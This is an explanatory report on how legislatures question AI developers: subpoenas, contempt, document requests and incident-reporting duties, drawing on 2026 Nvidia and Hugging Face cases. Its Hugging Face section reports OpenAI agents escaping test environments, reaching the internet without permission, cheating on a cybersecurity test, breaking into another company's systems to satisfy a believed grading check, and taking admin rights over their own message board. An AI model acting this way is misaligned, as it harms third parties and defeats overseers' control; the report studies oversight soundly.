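# Legislative oversight of AI developers: witnesses, documents and incident reporting

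## What legislatures need to know about AI developers, and how they can find out

In legislative oversight, a parliament or congress examines how the government uses its powers and how companies behave in fields where lawmakers may want to legislate. Committees do most of this work by questioning witnesses, requesting documents and publishing what they learn. On artificial intelligence, they mainly question a few frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some statutes define "frontier developer" more narrowly, by the computing power used to train a model or by the company's revenue. Frontier developers hold most of the evidence about what their models do, so a committee usually has to start by asking the company it is examining.

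### What outsiders can and cannot see

Anyone with a subscription can question a released model, and researchers learn a good deal that way. Much else stays inside the company unless it decides to share it. Logs record, step by step, what a model did in training, testing or use, including the commands it ran, the files it opened and, for many recent models, the reasoning it wrote out before acting. Developers also train models that they never sell, and outsiders may not know these exist. Companies also hold the results of internal tests. Developers often switch off safeguards for these tests to measure the most a model can do, so the tested model can behave quite differently from the product of the same name.

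Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, are a partial exception. Outsiders can test them as much as they like, but the developer still keeps the logs and test results from before release.

### The Hugging Face incident

From 11 to 13 July 2026, for example, AI agents broke into part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other firms and for researchers. An agent is a model set up to work through a task over many steps by itself, with tools such as a command line. The company disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack that an autonomous agent system had run from start to finish, gaining access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Staff had reconstructed the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events and had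 told law enforcement, but they did not know which model was behind it. They wrongly supposed that it was either a commercial model whose restrictions someone had defeated or an open-weight model with none.

The agents were OpenAI's, but OpenAI's security staff seem not to have known this at first. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the company contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as an ordinary customer, to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert on OpenAI's network prompted an investigation. On 20 July, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials and said it had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own inquiry. OpenAI concluded that its agents were the likely source and said so publicly on 21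 July. The identification therefore took records from both companies, though Hugging Face might eventually have traced the server name to OpenAI itself.

Only OpenAI could supply most of the rest. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quoted Helen Toner, who directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, asking the company to share "far more details" so that others could learn from the case. OpenAI (2026) promised on its incident page to release a technical report in the coming weeks, and the report came out five weeks after the first disclosure. By then, the two companies' records had provided answers to rather different questions.

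| Question | From Hugging Face's own systems | From OpenAI's records |
|---|---|---|
| What carried out the attack? | An autonomous agent system, model unknown | Mainly an unreleased research model that few OpenAI staff used, with a smaller part for the commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol |
| How large was it? | More than 17,000 logged events | More than 1,200 agents in contact with one another, about 700 of them in the attack |
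| What were the agents after? | No sign of a wish to do damage | A pass in a cybersecurity test |
| When did the trouble start? | Over a weekend in July | In May, inside OpenAI |
| What had OpenAI staff noticed beforehand? | Nothing on this | Signs in late May and an alert on 27 June |

The numbers of agents come from three researchers at the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research. MeriTalk reported that the researchers spent six days at OpenAI, so they too depended on the access the company allowed.

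The agents' purpose was also hard to establish from outside. In July Fortune (2026) reported that they had gone to Hugging Face to look for answers to a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) later reported that most of the agents already had the answer, which they had got by cheating, but believed that the scoring program would also check how they had found it. In many cases they kept attacking Hugging Face for days to satisfy that check, which OpenAI's version of the scoring program did not contain. An investigator needed both the agents' written reasoning and the scoring program's code to work this out, and OpenAI had both. An outsider also could not have known that OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, or that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed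 during the incident came from those 198.

What staff knew and did probably matters more to a committee. In late May, about six weeks before the attack, a team at OpenAI saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run in which agents were again exchanging messages, and the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop it. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI took the affected service offline and tightened its controls. It resumed the cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

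Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) presented the technical report as an admission that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It also wrote that, in early July, the leaders in charge of detecting and handling incidents had not understood the significance of the message board. That leaves open who did understand it and why those leaders were not told. The technical report includes the alert of 27 June, but the sixteen-point timeline in the blog post that OpenAI published the same day as the report does not. The outside researchers concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not determine when OpenAI learned of the behaviour, as MeriTalk noted, so this part of the story depends on OpenAI's own account.

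### What the information is for

Legislators want such information for three purposes, and a fact useful for one may not help much with another. To prepare laws, they need to know how common a problem is and what would prevent it, and they can't learn either from one dramatic case. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules (Boston 25 News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*). OpenAI wanted to work with Congress on mandatory national safety requirements, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026). A lawmaker weighing these proposals would want to know how often agents get out of test environments across the whole industry, including cases that nobody outside the developer noticed.

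Legislatures also oversee the government and its agencies, and a company can be a good source on what officials did or let pass. On 1 December 2026, members of two House committees questioned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, about how advanced AI chips had ended up in China despite American export rules, and about his dealings with President Trump. WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) reported that, by one member's account, Huang said the White House had given him guidance on his testimony. The committee received a copy of a White House memo to him. Legislators could similarly ask an AI developer whether it had told any agency about an incident, and what the agency then did.

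The remaining purpose is to inform the public. Customers, investors and voters can act on what a committee publishes even if no law follows. This purpose can conflict with the other two. A confidential briefing may give a lawmaker enough to draft a good clause without informing the public, while full publication can give attackers the details of a weakness that hasn't been fixed. A committee should therefore decide early which facts it wants for its own use and which it wants to publish.

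### Committees, regulators and prosecutors

A legislative committee can choose its subject, ask about lawful conduct and publish the answers, whereas a prosecutor needs a crime and someone to charge with it. The committee cannot fine a developer for poor safety practice or order it to stop a test, so its influence comes from publicity and from the legislature's power to change the law. A regulator applies a statute that specifies which firms it supervises and what duties they owe. Depending on the statute, it may inspect those firms, order changes and impose penalties, and its specialist staff can follow one industry for years.

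The Hugging Face case could interest all three. Hugging Face went to law enforcement before anyone had identified the source, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* said it was unclear whether Hugging Face would now withdraw its complaint. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. The apparent lack of intent may weaken a criminal case, since no person appears to have directed the agents to attack anyone. Intent matters much less to a committee, which can still ask why the on-call staff let the test run in June and what instructions they had.

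### Three routes to the information

Information reaches a legislature through voluntary cooperation, through compulsion in a single inquiry, or through standing duties that a statute imposes.

Voluntary cooperation, in which a company answers because it chooses to, is the quickest route. It is open to any member, including members of the minority party, which normally chairs no committees. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence's top Democrat*, reported on 28 July that OpenAI's chief executive was due to meet Senator Mark Warner that week, days after the disclosure. But the company also chooses what to hand over and when. House members who asked OpenAI to provide its incident logs by 24 August received some of them on 31 August, according to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI over copyright. A company that expects new laws or worried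 customers has reasons to be forthcoming, and OpenAI's technical report includes a good deal that reflects badly on the company, but a reader of a voluntary account cannot tell what was left out.

A committee can also compel a company to hand over information it would rather keep. In the United States it does this with a subpoena, a legally binding order to testify or produce documents; the British and Australian equivalent is a summons or an order to produce. The threat of one is often enough. Nvidia's Jensen Huang came to the Capitol "under the threat of a subpoena", according to CBS News' *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing*, and answered questions under oath behind closed doors for nearly 12 hours. Nvidia makes chips and is not itself a frontier developer, but the session gives a fair idea of what a committee can learn this way. According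 to Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on one of the committees, Huang acknowledged that some American AI chips had been diverted to China, which he had earlier denied, though he did not specifically say that he believed they were Nvidia's. The Republican chairman, Brian Mast, complained that the phrases he heard most were "I do not recall" and "I don't know". A subpoena also cannot by itself recover records that a witness has already deleted. Huang told the committees that he had regularly deleted his messages, including those with the president, but would keep them from now on, WXXI News reported.

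Compelling evidence also requires a committee to know what to ask. Before 21 July a committee had no reason to summon OpenAI about the attack on Hugging Face, because the public did not know that OpenAI was involved. A standing disclosure duty addresses this problem by requiring a company to publish information, or give it to an authority, without being asked. An incident-reporting duty is a disclosure duty triggered by a defined event, with a deadline for the report. These duties apply to every firm the statute covers and remain in force whichever party chairs the committee. If reports go to a regulator first, the committee learns of them only if the statute provides for that or the regulator passes them on.

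The drawback of reporting duties is that lawmakers must decide in advance what they want to hear about. Miranda Bogen, who founded the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Mother Jones that the state laws that pass largely ask companies to write their own safety plan and then follow it. Such a duty produces information on the subjects the company put in its plan. For incident reports, much depends on which event triggers the duty to report. The OpenAI case shows the effect of the wording, whether or not any existing law obliged the company to report the July attack. A duty to report serious harm to another company would have applied in July at the earliest, while a duty to report any unauthorised internet access from a test environment could have applied to what OpenAI's staff saw in late May.

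## Powers to compel testimony and documents

A committee that wants evidence from a company normally asks for it first and compels it only if the company refuses or stalls. Each further step takes longer and needs more people to agree, so both sides have reasons to settle early. The usual sequence in the US Congress is given below, with approximate times because no rule fixes most of them.

| Step | Who decides | What a refusal costs | Time |
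|---|---|---|---|
| Invitation to a hearing | The chair; other members can write too | Bad publicity | Days to weeks |
| Letter asking for a briefing or documents | Any member | Bad publicity, and a likely subpoena if the chair signed | One to several weeks |
| Transcribed interview | The chair, after talks with the witness's lawyers | Usually a subpoena | About a month |
| Subpoena | The chair alone in most House committees; in some Senate committees the chair with the minority's consent, or a vote | Exposure to contempt proceedings | The committee sets the date, often one to four weeks ahead |
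| Criminal contempt | The committee, then the full chamber, then the Justice Department | Up to 12 months in jail and a fine | Weeks or months to a vote, often a year or more to a verdict |
| Civil enforcement | The chamber, then a federal judge | A court order, with fines or jail for defying it | Months to years |

### How the House brought in Jensen Huang

The inquiry into Nvidia went through the first three steps in six months. In June 2026 Elizabeth Warren, the ranking member (the senior member from the minority party) of the Senate Banking Committee, invited Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to a public hearing on AI. Huang declined and, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang won't testify before the Senate on Nvidia's China chip sales*, offered senators a visit to the company's headquarters instead. Warren complained in the committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA President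 & CEO Jensen Huang's Declination to Testify* (2026) that the public deserved answers in an open forum, and her staff asked Nvidia for other dates. She could do little else because the Republican majority controlled the committee's subpoenas.

Three Republican House chairmen made the request that worked. On 29 October The New York Times had reported that US intelligence officials believed Alice Huang, an executive linked to the Singapore data-centre company Megaspeed, was passing information to Beijing. Megaspeed bought Nvidia chips, and she had a close relationship with Nvidia's Jensen Huang, to whom she is not related. On 4 November the chairmen of the Foreign Affairs Committee, the Intelligence Committee and the Select Committee on China asked Jensen Huang to a closed-door briefing on 18 November. IANS's *US lawmakers seek Nvidia answers on China claims* noted that this was a request,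 not a subpoena. The letter did not mention a subpoena, though its lead signatory, Brian Mast, had reportedly promised to issue one if Jensen Huang did not respond by 11 November, according to The Vanguard USA's *House Chairs Seek Closed-Door Briefing From Jensen Huang* (2026).

Huang resigned as chief executive that week, and on 12 November the chairmen wrote again. They now gave him until 8 p.m. the next day to agree to a transcribed interview on 1 December "or a subpoena will be issued", The Vanguard USA (2026) reported. Mast told reporters on the day of the letter that Huang had agreed to testify. This was 27 days after the committees first asked, and they had apparently not issued a subpoena. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, received a similar letter requesting an interview on 2 December.

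The change from a briefing to a transcribed interview mattered more than the change of date. A briefing may leave no record beyond the notes of those present. In a transcribed interview, a stenographer records every word, and members or their lawyers can pursue one subject for an hour, whereas a senator at a public hearing typically gets about five minutes a round. Witnesses usually attend transcribed interviews voluntarily and without taking an oath, while a deposition follows a subpoena and is sworn. Huang's session was sworn but apparently not subpoenaed.

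False statements in a committee's investigation are a federal crime even when the witness is not under oath, punishable by up to five years in prison, so the oath makes only a limited difference. The offence covers investigations conducted under the authority of a committee or another congressional body. It is doubtful that this includes a company's reply to a letter from a single minority member, which is one more reason a chair's letter gets a more careful answer.

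The chair can also decide who attends. WXXI News reported that only the two committees' chairs, their ranking members and one lawyer from each committee met with Huang and his team. The Intelligence Committee was due to take part, but its ranking member, Jim Himes, said that its own chairman had excluded it the day before.

### What the questioning of Huang yielded

The House committees released a transcript of nearly 300 pages three days later. By their count, Huang said "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times. *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) gives the total as 260, which is roughly one every three minutes. At one point a questioner asked whether he had a memory disorder. The count comes from a press release in which two chairmen accused Huang of "willful blindness", and it does not separate evasion from cases where a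 chief executive could not fairly be expected to answer from memory. The committees could do little in either case. A witness who says he has forgotten has not refused to answer, so contempt does not apply, and a prosecutor bringing a perjury charge would have to prove that he did remember.

Huang was more forthcoming about his dealings with the government. According to KPBS's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026), he said he had spoken to President Trump after the committees asked him to appear, but not about his testimony. He described a call in which Vice President JD Vance offered to reassure Nvidia's board that bringing Huang back as chief executive would not endanger national security. He confirmed that he had never received a counterintelligence debriefing about Alice Huang. Gregory Meeks, the ranking member on Foreign Affairs, asked about Nvidia's $25 million donation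 to the president's White House ballroom and the administration's decision a month later to allow sales of its H200 chips to China. Huang said the two were unrelated.

The committees learned at least as much from a second Nvidia witness, Teter, who gave evidence the day after Jensen Huang. Lawmakers told reporters that Teter had contradicted Jensen Huang. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reported Meeks's account that Teter told the committees Alice Huang had asked Jensen Huang for a job handling Nvidia's government relations in China. Meeks said Jensen Huang had not mentioned this the day before.

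On Thursday 3 December, Huang faced the Senate Banking Committee in public for nearly four hours, and some of his answers were clearer than they had been on Tuesday. When members asked him about smuggling on Tuesday, he said "I've seen reports" and referred to the staff who investigate them. On Thursday he acknowledged that people had smuggled computers containing Nvidia chips into China. He had also said on Tuesday that he did not know why Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in 2025. On Thursday he told senators that Megaspeed had seemed unwilling to let Nvidia's staff look at all the boxes of equipment, and that Teter then stopped sales, according to Associated Press' *Jensen Huang Faced Bruising Questions Over Affairs, Chip Smuggling* (2026).

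According to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*, Huang said he had learned the details of Teter's decision only that week. If that is true, the private questioning had pushed him to find out what his own company knew, but several senators clearly thought he had known all along. The private session was on the record, so senators could build on it in the public one, and anyone can now compare the two. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, and Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with export law.

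Shortly before the House published the transcript, Nvidia disclosed one of the week's more consequential facts outside the questioning. It told the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American listed companies, that an investigation into Huang's actions had identified "material weaknesses" in its financial controls and that it would delay its quarterly filings. Listed companies have a standing duty under securities law to make disclosures of this kind.

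### Who can issue a subpoena, and for what purpose

The US Constitution does not mention congressional subpoenas. The courts have inferred the power from Congress's job of making laws, and each chamber gives it to its committees through its rules. A committee does not need a judge's approval to issue a subpoena, but it must have a legislative purpose, because the power comes from lawmaking. In *Civil Enforcement of Congressional Authorities*, Garvey (2021) described Congress as gathering the information it considers necessary to oversee existing laws or to evaluate whether new ones are needed. The Supreme Court has explained how far this power extends in three cases.

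*McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927) arose from a Senate inquiry into why a former attorney general, Harry Daugherty, had not prosecuted certain crimes. The Senate summoned his brother Mally, who ran a bank in Ohio, and sent an officer to arrest him when he did not appear. The Supreme Court upheld the arrest. It held that the legislative power includes some means of compelling information, because a legislature cannot legislate wisely without information and people often do not volunteer it. An inquiry was valid if Congress could legislate on the subject and the inquiry could help it do so, even if there was no bill yet. AI safety, export controls and computer security pass this test easily.

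*Watkins v. United States* (1957) limited Congress's power to question witnesses. John Watkins, a labour organiser, answered questions from the House Un-American Activities Committee about himself but would not name people who he believed had left the Communist movement. The Court overturned his contempt conviction. It said that Congress has no general power to expose people's private affairs for the sake of exposure, and that a witness who risks prison must be able to tell what the committee is investigating and how a question relates to it. A chair should therefore state the subject of the inquiry at the start and, when a witness objects, explain why the question is relevant. Some of the questions to Huang about his private life would have been hard to defend without a link to the inquiry. The committees could point to the suspected intelligence connection, and when their chairmen wrote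 to him in November, they had called on Congress to pass four named bills on chips and technology exports.

*Trump v. Mazars* (2020) concerned subpoenas from House committees to the president's accountants and banks for his personal financial records. The Court required judges to look more closely at subpoenas for a president's personal papers. They must consider whether the committee really needs those papers or could get the information elsewhere, whether the subpoena is broader than necessary, how well the committee has shown its legislative purpose, and what burden the subpoena puts on the president. An AI developer cannot claim this protection for its own test results or logs. Lawyers might cite the case if a committee demanded a chief executive's private messages with the president, but the Court did not address that situation and it could be argued either way.

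A company generally cannot sue a congressional committee to block a subpoena. In *Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund* (1975), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution's protection for legislative speech and debate prevents judges from interfering with a subpoena that falls within Congress's legitimate work. The company must comply, negotiate, or refuse and defend itself later. Unlike an individual, a corporation has no Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination, so it cannot withhold its records on that ground.

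### The three kinds of contempt

If a witness defies a subpoena, Congress can start criminal proceedings, go to a civil court or punish the witness directly. Criminal contempt is the best known of these options. The Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, traces the offence to 1857, when Congress made it a crime to defy a subpoena. Until then, Congress had relied on its own powers. The offence is a misdemeanour, and the refusal must be wilful. If the committee and then the full chamber vote for contempt, the case goes to the federal prosecutor in Washington. Under the statute, the prosecutor has a "duty" to put the case to a grand jury, but the Justice Department has long treated the decision as its own. In 2022 it declined to prosecute Mark Meadows and Dan Scavino, two former White House officials whom the House had held in contempt.

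Congress can complete its stages quickly when the parties agree. On 25 July 2024 a Senate committee voted to subpoena Ralph de la Torre, the head of a bankrupt hospital company. He did not appear at the hearing in September, and on 25 September, two months after the subpoena vote, the full Senate voted without opposition to refer him for prosecution. But even a successful prosecution only punishes the witness and does not produce the testimony or documents, so a company prepared to let one executive face a short sentence could still withhold its records.

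Civil enforcement aims to obtain the records. The committee asks a federal judge to order compliance, and anyone who disobeys the order can face mounting fines or jail until they comply. A statute authorizes the Senate to bring such cases against private companies and individuals. The House has no such statute and sues under its own resolutions, which the courts have mostly accepted. The Congressional Research Service warned that a final ruling may come too late to be useful when the target is an executive official. Cases against private parties tend to go faster because they raise fewer constitutional questions, but they are still slow. The best guide to what an AI developer could do is probably a Senate subcommittee's dispute with Backpage, a classified-advertising website it was investigating over sex trafficking. The subcommittee subpoenaed the chief executive, Carl Ferrer, on 1 October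 2015. The Senate voted 96 to 0 in March 2016 to go to court, and a judge ordered him to hand over documents that August. On the same timetable, a committee that had subpoenaed OpenAI on the day the company admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack would get its order in May 2027.

Finally, each chamber can use its power of inherent contempt to arrest and hold a defiant witness on its own authority, as the Senate did with Mally Daugherty. The Senate last imprisoned someone this way in the 1930s, when it jailed William MacCracken, a lawyer, for ten days for letting clients remove papers that a committee had subpoenaed. He argued that the Senate could not punish him for something already done, but the Supreme Court disagreed in 1935. The precedent could matter for a technology company that deletes logs or messages after receiving a subpoena. Still, Garvey (2019), in *Congressional Subpoenas*,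 described the power as "long-dormant", and the Senate seems unlikely to detain the head of a large AI company today.

### What minority members can do, and what changes in January 2027

A committee's majority decides on subpoenas, either directly or by leaving them to the chair. Minority members can write letters, publish the replies and question witnesses who appear. In the House they can also insist on a day of hearings with witnesses of their choice, but they cannot force those witnesses to come. They can get a subpoena only by winning over some of the majority. In July 2025 a Democrat on a House Oversight subcommittee moved to subpoena the Justice Department's files on the financier Jeffrey Epstein, and the motion passed 8 to 2 because several Republicans voted for it. Nvidia faced similar bipartisan criticism in late 2026. Republican senators attacked its chief executive, Jensen Huang,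 as fiercely as Democrats did, and the Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, said he was willing to subpoena Nvidia's board.

Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). CBS News' *House lawmakers release Jensen Huang transcript from interview with Nvidia CEO* reported that Meeks, who is in line to chair the Foreign Affairs Committee, promised public hearings and witnesses from the administration. He has also mentioned other Nvidia executives, board members, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Secretary of State Marco Rubio as possible witnesses. As ranking member he could only invite them, but as chair he can compel those from Nvidia to testify, subject to the committee's rules. The Democrats who have been writing to OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack would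 gain the same power if they chair the relevant committees.

The handover also interrupts work in progress. Unanswered House subpoenas expire when each Congress ends on 3 January. The new House must adopt rules and appoint its committees before anyone can issue new ones, and it must decide whether to keep the Select Committee on China. A company that receives a House subpoena in December therefore has a reason to delay, though it risks facing a more hostile chair. The Senate continues from one Congress to the next, so its investigations carry over more easily.

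The Justice Department will still answer to President Trump in January, and he has defended Huang and said he hoped he could "get back to business". If Democrats hold a technology executive in contempt, federal prosecutors could drop the matter. Officials such as Lutnick and Rubio can also claim executive privilege, and those claims take years to litigate. Against private companies, the new committees' best tools are likely to be civil lawsuits and public hearings. The Senate has a stronger legal position than the House because it has an enforcement statute.

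### Britain, Australia and the European Parliament

British select committees have broad formal powers. The House of Commons authorises them to "send for persons, papers and records", and a committee can issue a formal summons to anyone in the country except members of either House. It does not need to show a legislative purpose, as American committees must. Party control matters somewhat less, because MPs elect the chairs by secret ballot and the parties share the posts, so opposition members chair some committees. A committee cannot itself punish anyone who refuses to comply. It reports the refusal to the Commons, which usually sends the case to its Committee of Privileges and then votes.

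The worst the witness can realistically expect is a reprimand. The Commons last fined someone in 1666 and last imprisoned someone in 1880, and lawyers doubt that it still has the power to do either. In 2018 Dominic Cummings, the former director of the Vote Leave campaign, refused to give evidence to the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee. The Commons admonished him in April 2019, almost a year after the committee summoned him, and that July he became the prime minister's chief adviser. In 2022 the Committee of Privileges recommended making it a criminal offence to refuse a summons without reasonable excuse, which would require an Act of Parliament.

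A summons has no force abroad. In 2018 the same committee repeatedly asked Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, to give evidence about disinformation and the misuse of personal data. He sent his chief technology officer instead. The committee's chair, Damian Collins, warned that it would summon him formally the next time he entered the country, and he stayed away. In November, members of nine parliaments met in London to question Facebook, and a chair marked with Zuckerberg's name was left empty.

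That same month the committee used its powers on an American visiting London. Ted Kramer ran Six4Three, a small software company that was suing Facebook in California, and he was carrying internal Facebook documents that a Californian judge had sealed. The Commons sent its serjeant-at-arms to his hotel, and officials escorted him to Parliament, where he was warned that he could be fined or imprisoned and handed over the papers. The committee published about 250 pages of them in December. The location of a person or document can therefore matter more than the company's nationality. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices there, so MPs can summon some of their staff even if they cannot reach the chief executives. The American Congress has the same difficulty with developers in China or France, but most of the leading developers are in the United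 States.

Australian committees can also summon people and documents. Under the Parliamentary Privileges Act 1987, either house may punish contempt with up to six months in prison, or a fine of up to A$5,000 for a person and A$25,000 for a company. The full chamber decides, and it must find that the conduct improperly interfered with its work. The fine is too small to deter a frontier developer, but the threat of prison can influence an executive testifying in person. In April 2024 Nick McKim of the Greens, who chaired a Senate inquiry into supermarket prices, warned the head of Woolworths, Brad Banducci, that he could be held in contempt if he kept avoiding a question about the company's return on equity. McKim's party was not in government. Governments seldom have a majority in the Australian Senate, and non-government senators chair many of its inquiries, so they can often use powers that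 a minority in Washington lacks. As in Britain, a summons is of little use against someone overseas.

The European Parliament cannot compel private persons to testify or produce documents. Its committees of inquiry examine alleged breaches of EU law or failures to apply it, and they can ask EU institutions and national governments for documents and officials. Companies attend voluntarily, as Zuckerberg did in Brussels in May 2018, on terms he had negotiated. Parliament's only real sanction is to take away a company's lobbying passes, which it did to Monsanto in 2017 and Amazon in 2024 after they failed to attend hearings. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from the makers of general-purpose AI models, and members of the Parliament have to press the Commission to use this power. Some national parliaments have stronger powers. In France, refusing to appear before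 a committee of inquiry carries up to two years in prison and a fine of €7,500, which could matter to Mistral, the main French developer.

### New York City's subpoena to SpaceX

New York's city council tested these powers on a frontier developer in October 2026, though it had hardly ever used its subpoena power before. City & State New York's *Where are the subpoenas Julie Menin touted?* (2026) reported in August that Menin had not issued a subpoena in her first eight months as the Council's speaker. A target might fight a subpoena in court and win, which would weaken every later threat to issue one. Alex Camarda of Reinvent Albany, a group that campaigns for open government, told the magazine that a threat can be more useful than the subpoena itself.

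Key4biz's *AI, New York convoca i big sotto giuramento* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta confirmed they would attend a hearing on 5 October after Menin threatened to subpoena them. SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, the maker of the Grok models, which Elon Musk merged into SpaceX in February) did not reply to the Council's requests. Menin then issued a subpoena, and the company replied by letter that it wanted to work with the city but would not attend the hearing, according to CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing*. The New York City Council's *Press Releases* describe the subpoena as the Council's first on record against a private actor. They also say it was issued after the hearing, but CBS News and Key4biz both reported it on the day of the hearing, so it must have come earlier.

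The Council cannot punish contempt itself. Under New York law, a body outside the courts that has issued a subpoena must ask the state Supreme Court, which is a trial court, to order compliance. The statutory penalty for ignoring the subpoena is only $50 plus costs and any damages. The recipient faces a serious risk only after a judge orders compliance, because disobeying that order is contempt of court.

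The Council secured SpaceX's testimony without a court ruling. EFE's *SpaceX testifica ante el Concejo Municipal de Nueva York* reported that the company asked for a meeting and agreed to testify after the Council formally notified it that it intended to petition the court. According to Menin in TVN24's *Wezwali firmę Muska. SpaceX będzie tłumaczyć się z AI*, the agreement came two days after the Council announced that it would go to court. The company testified by video link on 16 October, eleven days after the hearing it missed.

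The outcome leaves the Council's legal position untested. SpaceX has its headquarters in Texas and might have argued that a city council could not summon its staff from there, or that the inquiry went beyond the city's business. It may have expected a lawsuit to attract more attention than a few hours of questions, or expected to lose. Another company could still challenge the Council's power in court.

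The Council had summoned Musk or another representative of the AI business, which let SpaceX choose the witness. The company sent Gabriela Castillo Madrid, its senior director of global government affairs. EFE's *Nueva York considera «inaceptables» las explicaciones de SpaceX* reports that Menin called her testimony unacceptable and not credible, and complained that she had avoided discussing the dismissal of a former employee who had also testified. A subpoena that named the official responsible for safety testing, or demanded the test records, would have been harder to satisfy with someone from government affairs.

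## Requesting documents and judging the replies

SpaceX was able to send a government affairs director to New York because the Council had not specified which official it wanted. A document request has the same weakness if it lets the company decide what to send. A committee will usually learn more if it identifies the records and the period they cover, sets a deadline and tells the company to keep everything relevant. It also helps to ask questions that someone outside the company can partly answer.

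### Writing the request

A committee that wants to know how OpenAI dealt with agents that got out of their test environments could ask for the incident log, in which staff note each problem, when they noticed it and what they did. The request might cover every entry from 12 May to 21 July 2026 in which an agent reached the internet or another company's systems without permission. Agents first posted on their improvised message board on 12 May, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, and on 21 July OpenAI admitted its part in the attack on Hugging Face. Committee staff could compare the log with Hugging Face's records of the intrusion. They could also check the log for the alert of 27 June, which OpenAI has described publicly. If the alert were missing, either the log would be incomplete or OpenAI would be recording such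 alerts somewhere else.

A committee interested in a developer's safety culture does better to ask for the records that a good or bad culture leaves behind than for a description of it. If asked for a description, OpenAI would probably send a few pages about its values and training courses, and nobody outside the company could show that any of it was false. In September Richard Blumenthal (2026), a Democratic senator from Connecticut, asked OpenAI for any recommendations of its Safety and Security Committee, which advises the board, that the company had rejected or not carried out. Members of that committee would know whether any such recommendation exists on paper.

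Questions about what a company knew need particular care. In August Greg Casar (2026), a House Democrat from Texas, asked when OpenAI "first became aware" that its models could get around sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test them. OpenAI could honestly give more than one date, because one of its teams noticed the problem in late May and, by the company's account, its incident-response leaders had still not understood it in early July. Casar could have left less room for interpretation by asking when the on-call staff, the head of security, the chief executive and the board's committee each first received a report, and by requesting a copy of each.

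A preservation demand tells a company to stop deleting anything relevant, including through routine clean-ups. The best model from 2026 is the letter that the attorneys general of 15 states sent to OpenAI on 3 August (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They listed 11 categories of material to keep, including material on OpenAI's discovery of the intrusion, earlier intrusions by its agents, and staff complaints or recommendations about safeguards. They warned that a failure to preserve could bring court sanctions if anyone sued, and demanded that OpenAI not punish whistleblowers. Most categories begin with "All materials relating in any way to". Such broad wording suits a demand to keep documents but not a request to hand them over, because a company could spend months reviewing them or hide the useful ones among the rest.

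Neither Casar's letter, sent a week later, nor Blumenthal's contained a preservation demand. Destroying records to obstruct a committee's investigation is a federal crime even without a demand, but a written one makes the intent easier to prove. Another reason to send a demand quickly is that AI agents may alter the evidence themselves. By 19 July OpenAI's agents had administrator rights over the system that held their main message board, and OpenAI copied the board the next day. A preservation demand should therefore cover backup copies and the model itself, which investigators may later want to test.

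Casar gave OpenAI two weeks and received a reply after three. A committee can set an earlier deadline for existing records than for written explanations. OpenAI showed outside researchers about 285 agent transcripts within roughly ten days of tracing the attack to its own systems. It had picked those transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, and a fuller set took until mid-August, so a committee that sets an early deadline will probably have to ask again.

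### The letters to OpenAI

In their letter of 10 August, 29 House Democrats asked OpenAI to publish its logs of the incident and answer 23 questions, many with several parts. As members of the minority party, they could not compel a reply (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*). Blumenthal, also in the minority, sent seven questions on 9 September and asked for answers by 24 September. The table sorts both sets of questions by what an answer would reveal. Some questions fit more than one row, so the counts are approximate.

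| What an answer would reveal | Casar | Blumenthal | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened in July, and which models took part | 6 | 0 | Hugging Face's logs and the agents' transcripts |
| What OpenAI knew, and what controls it had | 7 | 2 | Alerts, staff messages and committee minutes |
| How often its agents had done similar things | 5 | 2 | Records of affected companies, website owners and outside testers |
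| What OpenAI did afterwards, and what it plans | 4 | 2 | Later incidents and the test results of new models |
| How complete the published account is | 1 | 1 | Findings by outside researchers |

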